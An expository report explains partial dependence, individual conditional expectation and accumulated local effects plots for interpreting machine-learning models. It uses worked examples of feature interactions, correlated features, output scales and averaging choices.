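# Partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots: feature interactions, and concepts absent from the data

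## Prediction functions, features and interactions

Partial dependence (PD) plots, individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots show how a trained machine-learning model's prediction changes as one of its inputs changes. They are useful mainly for models that are too large to read directly, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees. Jerome Friedman introduced PD plots in 2001. Goldstein and colleagues added ICE plots in 2015 to show differences between individual cases that a PD plot averages away. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced ALE plots for data with correlated inputs.

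### Rows, columns and the function f

In a data table with one row per case, a model learns to predict one column, the target, from other columns, the features. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of 270 patients. Its 13 features include age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test, and its target is whether heart disease is absent or present.

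Training searches for a function that predicts a row's target well from its features. The result is the prediction function, f. For a row x = (x1, x2, …, xp), the output f(x) may be a quantity such as a price, a class such as "disease present", or the probability of a class. After training, f is fixed, and anyone with access to it can evaluate it at any combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in reality. PD, ICE and ALE plots need only this access and a table of rows, so they work for almost any kind of model.

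All three plots show how the prediction function f changes as one feature changes. *Feature Effects*, part of a course at LMU Munich, calls this change a feature effect. In the heart-disease case, f has 13 arguments, but a flat plot can show only one or two, so each method has to handle the rest. An ICE curve holds them fixed at one patient's values. A PD curve averages f over the values of all patients. An ALE curve adds up the average changes in f over narrow steps, using for each step only the patients whose own value of the plotted feature lies there.

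A concept is a property that people use to describe cases, and it does not have to be a column in the data. For example, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, none of which records obesity.

The plots describe f, and they describe the world that produced the data only to the extent that f matches it. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses separate notation for the unknown true function that links features to target and the model's approximation to it. The gap between the two can be large enough to see in the plots. *Technical Report* (2019), a paper on an alternative way to compute partial dependence, shows PD and ICE plots of New York apartment rents against the number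 of bathrooms for different models of the same 10,000 listings, and the curves differ meaningfully.

Even a very accurate f does not establish whether changing a feature would change the actual rent. A curve that rises with the number of bathrooms means that f predicts a higher rent when the input is higher. A landlord who adds a bathroom may still be unable to charge more, because apartments with many bathrooms also tend to be large, and their size may explain the higher rent. LMU Munich's *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020) treats a model's failure to capture causal relationships as a separate problem from interactions and strongly correlated features.

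### Additive functions and interactions

A function of two features is additive if it is a sum of a function of one and a function of the other:

f(x1, x2) = g(x1) + h(x2).

If x1 goes from a to b, f changes by g(b) − g(a). The term h(x2) cancels, so the change is the same at every value of x2, and a single curve, the graph of g, fully describes how f responds to x1.

An interaction is a failure of additivity: the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give a version for smooth functions of many features. Features xj and xk interact if

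E[(∂²f / ∂xj ∂xk)²] > 0.

The inner derivative measures how fast the slope of f in xj changes as xk changes. Squaring it stops positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. If xj and xk do not interact, f is the sum of a function that does not depend on xj and one that does not depend on xk. If xj interacts with no other feature, f is the sum of a function of xj alone and a function of the other features.

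*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, has a small example with two models of house prices.

| Location | Size | Price, additive model | Price, model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

In the additive model, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location. In the model with an interaction, it costs 200,000 more in a good location and 100,000 more in a bad one. The difference between the two size effects is 0 in the first model and 100,000 in the second. The same check works for any function f. Computing f at the four combinations of two values of each feature and taking the difference of the differences always gives zero if f is additive.

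When size and location interact, size no longer has a single effect. Molnar starts from the small house in a bad location and gets a size effect of 100,000, with an extra 100,000 for houses that are both big and in a good location. Starting from the good location instead gives a size effect of 200,000. Both accounts reproduce all four prices. The main effect, the part of f assigned to one feature alone, therefore depends on a convention as well as on f, and PD and ALE follow different conventions.

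Some models represent interactions as explicit terms. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a model whose score is the sum of a constant, f1(x1), f2(x2) and a two-feature term f12(x1, x2). A reader can plot each of these functions directly. A random forest or a neural network has no such terms, so the analyst has to examine f by changing its inputs and observing its predictions.

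### Interaction without correlation, correlation without interaction

In this report, features are correlated if their values are statistically dependent in the data, whether or not the relationship is linear. Correlation can occur without interaction, and vice versa, because correlation is a property of the data and interaction is a property of the prediction function f. An analyst can measure correlation before training any model, and can see interaction without any data if f has a short formula.

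In the rows (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the features x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated, but they do not interact in f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, because raising x1 by 1 adds 1 to f whatever x2 is. In the rows (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the features are independent, because each value of x1 occurs once with each value of x2. Yet on these rows f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 consists entirely of their interaction. Moving x1 from −1 to 1 lowers f by 2 when x2 = −1 and raises it by 2 when x2 = 1.

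A dataset of three rows can have both at once and is still small enough to compute every plot by hand. It pairs the product function with the correlated rows:

| Row | x1 | x2 | f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these rows x1·x2 equals x1², which is a function of x1 alone and so has no interaction. The two functions give the same three predictions and differ only at combinations absent from the data, such as (1, −1), where the product is −1 and the square is 1. Much of the disagreement between the plots comes from cases like this, where correlation and interaction occur together.

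König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show how easily interactions and dependencies are confused in practice. In their house-price example, longitude and latitude are of little use separately but highly predictive in combination with the other features. This is an interaction, because together they fix the exact location. Proximity to the ocean is useful by itself, but the coordinates can stand in for it because the features depend on each other. The effects of interaction and dependence can also cancel out. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where both features are normal with variance 1. With c = 0 and uncorrelated features, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y and both together explain all of it. The shares are exactly the same with c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, so a score of how well each set of features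 predicts Y cannot distinguish a case with neither interaction nor correlation from one with substantial amounts of both.

The distinction between interaction and correlation also determines which plot to use. ICE curves are designed to reveal interactions, and ALE curves are designed to handle correlated features. A one-feature ALE curve can hide an interaction, as a PD curve can, although ALE is often said to handle both problems.

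### The output scale

Whether f has an interaction depends on the units of its output. Many classifiers first compute the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class, and then convert the log-odds to p with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) defines a logistic additive model as a sum of one-feature functions passed through σ.

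A model can have an interaction in probability but none in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are x1 + x2, which is additive. When x2 = 0, raising x1 from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.500 to 0.731, a gain of 0.231. When x2 = 2, the same step moves it from 0.881 to 0.953, a gain of 0.072. The second gain is smaller because the sigmoid flattens as it nears 1.

The additive house prices behave the same way. Going from small to big adds 100,000 in both locations, but it multiplies the price by 1.5 in the good location and by about 1.67 in the bad one, so a model that returned the logarithm of the same prices would contain an interaction. In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Ding demonstrates the reverse case by simulating 1,000 rows in which log(y) is x1 + x2 plus noise. The interaction coefficient is about −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in a regression for log(y), but it is significant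 in a regression for y.

Statisticians call such an interaction removable. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) caution against removing one by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret, and their lung-cancer example shows that the data may not be enough to choose a scale. Relative to people with neither exposure, current smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people with heavy asbestos exposure 10.2 times, and people with both 43.1 times. The relative risk for people with both would be 30.9 if the excess risks added and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The observed value was significantly below the multiplicative prediction and not significantly different from the additive one, so there is an interaction on the log scale and no clear evidence of one on the risk scale. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop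 smoking. The number of extra cases matters for that decision, which favours the additive scale.

A plot's vertical axis needs to be labelled with its scale. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a paper on rule-based prediction, states that its ALE curves for survival data show contributions to the log relative hazard, the logarithm of a patient's event rate relative to a baseline. A reader who thought the curves showed changes in survival probability would misread them.

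Rescaling cannot remove every interaction. Berrington de González and Cox point out that a removable interaction cannot involve a reversal of effect, such as a treatment that helps men on average and harms women. The product x1·x2 has such a reversal, since raising x1 raises f when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative. An order-preserving change of scale keeps the direction of each effect, so it cannot make the two effects equal. If both features were always positive, taking logs would remove the interaction, because log(x1·x2) = log(x1) + log(x2) is additive. In the three-row example the features take both signs, so the interaction cannot be removed.

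### Averaging over the other features

To draw one curve for x1, a method has to average over x2, and there are two distributions it can use.

The marginal distribution of x2 is its distribution in the whole dataset, regardless of x1. Averaging over it means setting x1 to the chosen value in every row, keeping each row's own x2, and taking the mean prediction. In symbols, with capitals for random quantities and p for a density,

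E[f(x1, X2)] = ∫ f(x1, x2) p(x2) dx2.

The conditional distribution is the distribution of x2 among rows that have the chosen value of x1. Averaging over it means keeping only the rows whose x1 is at or near that value:

E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x1] = ∫ f(x1, x2) p(x2 | x1) dx2.

The two averages integrate the same function with different weights. When the features are independent, p(x2 | x1) = p(x2) and the averages are equal. In the three-row example they are far apart, because at x1 = 1 the marginal distribution puts a third of the weight on each of x2 = −1, 0 and 1, while the conditional distribution puts all of it on x2 = 1. Apley shows the same difference with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. At x1 = 0.3, marginal averaging covers the entire range of x2, most of it far from any data point, while conditional averaging stays near x2 = 0.3.

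Marginal and conditional averaging both have drawbacks. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) criticizes marginal averaging because it can include feature combinations that do not occur in the data, where f may be unreliable. Conditional averaging avoids these combinations but can attribute one feature's effect to another. If f does not depend on x1 but rises with x2, and x2 rises with x1, the conditional average also rises with x1. Apley compares this to omitting a relevant variable from a regression.

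PD plots average f over the marginal distribution. ALE plots use the conditional distribution and average changes in f instead of f itself. The term "marginal plot" can be confusing because Apley uses it for a plot of the average of f over the *conditional* distribution, while some software uses it for PD plots.

The right average depends on what the analyst wants to know. Chen and colleagues tested this with Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the features and requires the same choice of distribution. For a model of loan default, they set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster, because the marginal version gives credit only to features that f uses. They then used real gene-expression data from leukaemia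 patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional version recovered more of the 40. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the marginal version gives no credit to a dropped gene, even if it is one of the true causes.

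## Partial dependence and what its average hides

*Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) presents gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the trees before it. The resulting model has too many trees to understand by reading them, so the paper also presents several tools for interpreting it, including the partial dependence plot.

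### Computing a PD curve

Let S be the feature to plot and C all the other features. The partial dependence of f on x_S is the marginal average introduced in the previous section:

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C,

where p(x_C) is the marginal distribution of the other features. S can also hold two features, which turns the curve into a surface.

Nobody knows p(x_C) exactly, so in practice a mean over the n rows of a dataset replaces the integral:

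PD(x_S) ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x_S, x_C of row i).

The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the plotted feature.
2. Write the first grid value into that feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run f on every row and take the mean of the predictions.
4. Repeat for the other grid values and join the means with a line.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses age as its example, with a grid of 20, 30 and so on up to 80. For the 270 heart patients of the previous section, this grid requires 7 × 270 = 1,890 predictions. The point at age 20 is the mean prediction for all 270 patients, with age set to 20 and each patient's chest pain and thallium result unchanged. A categorical feature needs no grid. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, sets the season of every day in a bike-rental dataset to summer, averages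 the predicted rentals, and repeats this for the other three seasons.

Each grid value requires a pass over the data, which can be slow on a large table. For decision trees, Friedman gives a shortcut that uses only the tree. At a split on the plotted feature, the computation follows the branch that matches the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way.

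For the three-row example from the previous section, with f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, these steps give:

| x1 set to | Row 1 (x2 = −1) | Row 2 (x2 = 0) | Row 3 (x2 = 1) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The PD curve of x1 is flat at zero. Yet as x1 goes from −1 to 1, the prediction for row 1 falls by 2 and the prediction for row 3 rises by 2. Only in row 2 does x1 make no difference. (Each row's column of predictions is its ICE curve, so the PD curve is the mean of the ICE curves.)

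The curve is flat because of the interaction, not because six of the nine predictions are extrapolations to feature combinations that no row contains. The same function also has a PD of zero everywhere on the previous section's four rows, where the features are independent and every combination occurs.

### How opposite effects cancel

For a smooth f, the slope of the PD curve at any point is the average of the slopes of f over the rows, with x_S set to that point. If the slopes differ in sign, they cancel. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, constructed a process in which they cancel completely:

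Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise.

The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the noise is normal with variance 1, and 1(X3 ≥ 0) equals 1 when X3 is zero or more and 0 otherwise. When X3 is negative, the last term vanishes and the slope in X2 is −5. When X3 is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = 5. Each case has probability one half. Averaging the noise-free function over X1 and X3 gives

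PD(x2) = 0.2·E[X1] − 5·x2 + 10·x2·P(X3 ≥ 0) = 0 − 5·x2 + 5·x2 = 0.

Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from this process and trained a gradient boosting model on them, with trees deep enough to represent interactions among all three features. In the model's PD plot, X2 appeared to have no meaningful relationship with the predictions. They call this conclusion "plainly wrong" because a scatterplot of the same sample shows that Y depends on X2.

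In the formula, moving X2 from −1 to 1 changes the noise-free value by 10 in every row, up in half and down in the other half. The same move in X1 changes it by 0.4. The terms in X2 account for about 89% of the variance of Y, and the term in X1 for about 0.1%. But the PD curve of X1 has a slope of 0.2, while the curves of X2 and X3 are flat. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes how Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy measure a numerical feature's importance by the standard deviation of its PD curve. For this process, their measure would rank X1 first and give X2 and X3 a score of zero. The chapter warns that the measure ignores interactions.

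Exact cancellation needs a coincidence, such as the even split in X3. Partial cancellation is probably more common, and it is harder to notice because the curve looks informative. If X3 were zero or more in 80% of rows, the PD curve of X2 would have a slope of −5 + 10 × 0.8 = 3, although no row has a slope of 3.

Molnar's chapter gives a real example, a model that predicts whether a penguin is female. Its PD curve shows the predicted probability falling as body mass increases. Separate curves for the three species show the same decline for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but body mass has little effect on the prediction for Chinstrap penguins. The pooled curve does not reveal this difference. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a PD plot alone can never show whether f is additive.

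### What a PD curve recovers

PD does recover the effect of a feature exactly in two situations. If f is additive, so that f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C), then

PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)].

The expectation is a constant, so the curve is g moved up or down. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use a standard test function with independent features, all uniform between 0 and 1:

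f(x) = 10·sin(π·x0·x1) + 20·(x2 − 0.5)² + 10·x3 + 5·x4.

The other terms average about 12.75, so the PD curve of x2 is 20·(x2 − 0.5)² + 12.75. The curve has exactly the right shape, and the other features affect only its height.

If f is multiplicative, so that f(x) = g(x_S)·h(x_C), then

PD(x_S) = g(x_S)·E[h(X_C)],

and the curve is g stretched or shrunk by a constant factor. Another test function in the same paper is 15·x0³·cos(π·x0)·(x1 − 1)²/2, where x1 has mean 0 and variance 0.5. The factor that contains x1 averages 0.75, so the PD curve of x0 has three quarters of the height of 15·x0³·cos(π·x0) at every point.

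Friedman writes that in both cases PD completely describes how f varies with the plotted feature. The multiplicative case needs an exception when the factor E[h(X_C)] is zero. For the product x1·x2, x2 has mean 0 over the three rows, so the PD curve for x1 is zero everywhere. In Goldstein and colleagues' process, the term containing X2 is X2 times a factor of −5 or 5, and that factor also averages to zero. Even when the mean of h is not zero, the curve gives the shape of g but not the size or direction of the effect in any particular row, because h may be negative in some rows and positive in others.

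Neither result requires independent features. On the three perfectly correlated rows, the PD values of f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 are −1, 0 and 1, which give the correct slope of 1. The conditional averages are −2, 0 and 2, which give a slope of 2 because they also include the effect of x2. Friedman gives this as the reason for averaging over the marginal distribution. The guarantee holds only if f is additive or multiplicative everywhere, including at combinations of values that the data do not contain.

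Training an additive model is one way to ensure that PD plots are complete. Friedman did this with 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, predicting income from 13 other answers. Each tree in the model had a single split and so used only one feature. The sum of the trees therefore had no interactions, and the PD plots showed everything in it. This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The average error was 0.60 times that of the best constant prediction, and allowing trees with up to 21 leaves lowered this ratio only to 0.59. For the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, the same change lowered the ratio from 0.58 to 0.46, which suggests that interactions mattered there and that one-feature PD plots would leave something out.

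### Friedman's caveat

For other functions, Friedman stated that the average can be a useful summary under one condition. When the remaining features are fixed at particular values, f becomes a function of x_S alone, and the form of that function generally depends on the values chosen. This dependence must not be too strong. Goldstein and colleagues paraphrase the caveat as a condition on the "dependence" of the plotted features on the remaining ones, which a reader could mistake for a warning about correlated features. The caveat in the 2001 paper is about interaction, because it concerns how much the form of the curve depends on the other features.

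The paper offers two checks. The first is to compare the average curve with the curves for a few randomly chosen rows, an idea Goldstein and colleagues later developed into the ICE plot. The second is to compute the PD of x_S and the joint PD of all the remaining features, then measure how closely their sum or product reproduces the predictions. This second check would have exposed the problem with X2. The PD of X2 is 0 and the joint PD of X1 and X3 is 0.2·x1, so the two PDs together explain less than 0.2% of the variance of the noise-free function.

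### Whether a flat curve is a wrong answer

The flat PD curve is correct as an average, since the average prediction in the process of Goldstein and colleagues does not change when X2 goes from −1 to 1 in every row. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen accepts this point for a similar example but concludes that the curve may be right about the average effect and still be wrong about individuals. The example is Y = X1² − 15·X1·X2 + noise, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The PD curve of X1 is x1², which varies only between 0 and 1, while for a row with X2 = 1 the value falls from 16 to −14 as X1 rises from −1 to 1.

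Some decisions do depend on the average. Goldstein and colleagues used data from 156 patients in a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, to train a model that predicted each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a measure of depressive symptoms, after 15 weeks. The PD plot for treatment was flat, meaning that the model predicted the same average score for either treatment. This result would be relevant to a clinic that had to give every patient the same treatment.

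A clinician choosing a treatment for each patient needs to know more than the average. The predicted difference between the two treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points across patients, almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones. These are predictions from a model of a small sample, not measured differences between treatments, but they show that treatment does affect the model's predictions.

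If f ignores a feature, that feature's PD curve must be flat, but a flat PD curve does not imply that f ignores the feature. The curve shows only the mean over rows, which can stay constant even when the feature changes the predictions for individual rows.

Under certain conditions, the average even has a causal meaning. Dassen, following Zhao and Hastie, compares PD with the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for calculating the effect of an intervention:

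E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C).

The left side is the mean outcome if someone set X_S to x_S for the whole population. The right side is the PD of a model that predicts the mean of Y perfectly. The formula is valid if X_S affects none of the other features and those features block every "back-door" path, which is a non-causal connection between X_S and Y, such as one created by a common cause.

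Dassen tested this on simulated data with random forests. When a feature Z influenced both X and Y, the PD curves of X were close to the true intervention curve, except at the extremes of X. When X influenced Y only through Z, the true curve rose with X, but the PD curves were much flatter, and in four of the nine combinations of noise level and sample size they sloped downwards. A perfect model here would use only Z, and its PD curve for X would be exactly flat, because changing the X column leaves Z unchanged. A flat curve can therefore describe f correctly but misrepresent the average effect of X in the world, even without an interaction.

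### How far a PD curve can move

A PD curve depends on f and on the distribution of the other features, so a change in either can move it. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, illustrate the role of the data with a function that equals 1 when x1·x2 > 0 and 0 otherwise. At any positive x1 its PD is the probability that X2 is positive, and at any negative x1 it is the probability that X2 is negative. The curve can take opposite shapes while f stays the same:

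| X2 uniform between | PD at negative x1 | PD at positive x1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Baniecki and colleagues prove that if the predictions never exceed B in absolute value, a change in the data moves PD at any point by at most 2B·d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. The limit is loose. Between the first two rows of the table, d is 0.5 and the limit is 1, which is already the largest shift possible for a function with values between 0 and 1. The actual shift is 0.25.

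They also measured how far the curves move in practice, using neural networks trained on three datasets. They changed the data used for averaging in two ways: by adding random noise, and by using a search algorithm to shift the curve as much as possible. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, the search could drastically change the PD values in most cases. On a synthetic dataset of 5,000 rows, the values were hard to move much. PD was more robust on average than the conditional average. Still, whoever supplies the rows for a PD plot has some control over the curve without changing the model.

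When the model changes, its PD curve can change by at most the largest difference between the old and new predictions at any input, including inputs that never occur. Two models can therefore agree on every row of the data and have different PD curves. On the three-row dataset, x1·x2 and x1² give identical predictions, but the first has a PD of 0, 0, 0 and the second has a PD of 1, 0, 1. Both models are equally accurate on those rows, so testing accuracy there can't show which curve to believe.

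Claes and colleagues train a neural network to minimize a weighted sum of its prediction error and the squared gap between its PD curve and one that an expert prescribes. On the five-feature test function above, with 300, 150 and 50 training rows, these networks had lower prediction error than ordinary ones, and their PD was closer to the truth. The prescribed curve had the correct form in these tests. However, the method constrains only an average. If X2 has mean zero, adding 10·x1·x2 to a model leaves the PD curve of x1 unchanged, so a network can match the expert's curve while its predictions for individual cases differ greatly from what the expert expects.

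PD curves also vary by chance. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the trained model from errors that come from averaging over a limited number of rows. The variance from averaging is the variance of the predictions across rows at the chosen value of x_S, divided by the number of rows. For the noise-free function of Goldstein and colleagues at x2 = 1, the predictions are close to −5 or 5, so with 1,000 rows the standard error is about 0.16. If X3 happened to be zero or more in 520 of the 1,000 rows, the PD curve of X2 would have a slope of 0.2, the same as the curve of X1. Without interactions, this error affects only the height of the curve, and Heiß and colleagues show that it disappears once the curve is centred to have mean zero.

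Their simulations also compared averaging over the training data with averaging over data the model has not seen, a choice on which users disagree. Unseen data are preferable in theory, but the bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger number of rows usually mattered more. Cross-validation, which trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their curves, reduced the error from variation between trained models, especially for models that overfit.

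*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) extends the comparison to a "Rashomon set", a collection of different models that predict about equally well. It computes a feature's PD curve for every model in the set and treats agreement among the curves as strong evidence that the effect comes from the phenomenon rather than from one model. Agreement guards against the quirks of a single model, but it cannot reveal effects that cancel in the average. Every accurate model of Goldstein and colleagues' process has a nearly flat PD curve for X2, so a reader who saw the curves agree could still wrongly conclude that X2 does not matter.

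## Individual conditional expectation: one curve per observation

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot can reveal effects that cancel in a PD curve, because it shows the predictions before averaging, with one curve for each row of the data. Goldstein and colleagues also developed two variants that make differences between curves easier to see, and a test of whether those differences come only from noise.

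### Computing the curves

If x_S is the plotted feature and x_C the other features, the ICE curve of row i is

ICE_i(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C of row i).

The computation goes row by row:

1. Take a row and hold its x_C fixed.
2. Set x_S to each value on a grid and record the prediction.
3. Join the predictions with a line, and put a dot at the row's own value of x_S.
4. Do the same for the other rows.

Goldstein and colleagues use the values of x_S in the data as the grid, so n rows need n² predictions, or 72,900 for the 270 heart patients. On the same grid, an ICE plot needs no more predictions than a PD curve, because both use the same ones. Averaging the ICE curves at each grid value gives the PD curve exactly:

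(1/n) · Σ ICE_i(x_S) = (1/n) · Σ f(x_S, x_C of row i) = PD(x_S).

The average can be hard to see among many ICE curves, so *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, recommends drawing the PD curve on top. Friedman's shortcut for decision trees does not work for ICE curves because it does not compute predictions for individual rows.

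The "conditional expectation" in the name is the expectation of Y given x_S and x_C, which a model trained to predict the mean of Y estimates. An ICE curve follows this estimate as x_S changes, without averaging over the conditional distribution of the other features or any other distribution. *midr* (2025), a paper on interpreting black-box models, calls a single curve a "ceteris paribus" (other things equal) curve, which is perhaps clearer, and describes an ICE plot as a collection of them.

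In the three-row example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2. Row 1 has x2 = −1, so its ICE curve for x1 is the line −x1. Row 2 has x2 = 0, so its curve stays at zero. Row 3 has x2 = 1, so its curve is the line x1. The slopes −1, 0 and 1 average to zero, which is the slope of the PD curve. On an ICE plot, the lines cross at the origin, so the interaction is obvious.

### Parallel curves and interactions

Suppose that x_S does not interact with the other features, so that f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C). For any two rows i and j,

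ICE_i(x_S) − ICE_j(x_S) = h(x_C of row i) − h(x_C of row j).

The term g(x_S) cancels, so the vertical gap between the two curves does not depend on x_S, and the curves are parallel. If the gap between any two curves changes with x_S, f cannot have this additive form, and x_S must interact with at least one other feature. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it also holds for correlated features.

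ICE curves are parallel only if they differ by a vertical shift. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) shows ICE curves for f(x1, x2) = sin(x1 + x2) + x1, where changing x2 moves the sine wave sideways. The curve is x1 + sin(x1) at x2 = 0 and x1 − sin(x1) at x2 = π. The gap between them is 2·sin(x1), which varies with x1, so they are not parallel. If x2 is uniform over a full period of the sine, the sine term averages to zero and the PD curve is the straight line x1.

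The rule also works for decision trees, for which the derivative definition of an interaction is of little use. A tree's prediction is constant between splits, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, restate Friedman and Popescu's definition using differences in f instead of derivatives. A reader can see these differences by comparing two ICE curves.

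Non-parallel curves prove that f contains an interaction, but parallel curves rule one out only at the grid values and for the combinations of other features in the plotted rows. For example, if x2 were 1 in every row, the product x1·x2 would give identical ICE curves for x1.

Goldstein and colleagues used the rule to check whether a model had learned an interaction that did not exist. They simulated 1,000 rows of Y = X1² + X2 + noise and trained a generalized additive model (a sum of smooth functions) that included an unnecessary function of X1·X2. The ICE curves for X1 were all parabolas of about the same shape at different heights, so the extra function had contributed little.

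Curves can also diverge without crossing. In Molnar's house-price model with an interaction, the curve for a good location is higher throughout and steeper than the curve for a bad one. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, the curves for predicted heart disease risk diverge between chest pain types 3 and 4, where the predicted risk rises sharply for only some patients.

Curves that cross are stronger evidence of an interaction than curves that only fan out, because an order-preserving change of the output scale cannot remove a crossing. If row i has the higher prediction at one value of x_S and row j at another, this remains true after taking logarithms or converting log-odds to probabilities. Curves that only fan out may become parallel on another scale. For example, the curves of a product of positive functions are parallel on a log scale. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu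 and Hiabu, 2026) builds a model from products of this type and requires every factor to be positive, because a factor that changes sign would reverse the effect of the others, as x2 does in x1·x2.

An interaction in f can be a sign of correlation in the data. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) uses a classifier that distinguishes real rows from artificial ones, and treats non-parallel ICE curves as a hint that the artificial rows have lost some of the dependencies between features. For example, suppose a generator imitates the three-row dataset by reproducing the values of each feature correctly but pairing them at random. With equal numbers of real and artificial rows, the best classifier gives a probability of 0.75 that a row is real when x1 = x2, and 0 otherwise. Each ICE curve for x1 then has a single peak at the row's own x2, while the PD curve is flat at 0.25.

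### Centred and derivative curves

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to judge whether they are parallel. A centred ICE plot (c-ICE) removes these differences by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point x*:

c-ICE_i(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C of row i) − f(x*, x_C of row i).

If f is additive in x_S and the other features, every row's centred curve equals g(x_S) − g(x*), so the curves coincide. Any remaining spread comes from an interaction. In the three-row example with x* = −1, all three curves start at 0 and reach −2, 0 and 2 at x1 = 1. These values are the changes in each row's prediction when x1 moves from −1 to 1.

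Goldstein and colleagues show the benefit of centring with a random forest that predicts the median home price in small areas of Boston. The PD curve for the average age of the homes is largely flat, and the uncentred ICE curves are stacked on top of each other. After centring, the predicted price clearly rises with age in some areas and falls in others. The interactions produce differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

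*Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, plots the predicted probability of cervical cancer against age, with each woman's curve centred at 14, the youngest age in the data. For most women the prediction stays the same until about 45 and then rises. For a few women whose predicted probability is already above 0.4, it changes little at higher ages. The probability scale does not explain this difference, because a small step in log-odds moves a probability near 0.4 about five times as far as one near 0.05. A model additive in log-odds would therefore give those women a larger increase in probability.

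The choice of x* changes how the centred curves look. Goldstein and colleagues found that the lowest or highest observed value gives the most readable plots. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) uses the feature's mean. Centred curves always meet at x*, even when f has a strong interaction there, so a narrow bundle around that point is not evidence of a weak interaction. An error in f at x* also shifts the row's whole centred curve, which is a risk at the extremes, where data may be scarce. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) instead subtracts each curve's own mean over the grid, so the centring does not depend on a single point.

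A derivative ICE plot (d-ICE) shows the slope of each ICE curve. If f is the sum of a function g of x_S and a function of the other features, the slope is g′(x_S) for every row and the plot shows a single line. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of x_S, which is high where the interaction is strong. In the three-row example, the d-ICE curves are horizontal lines at −1, 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is the same everywhere.

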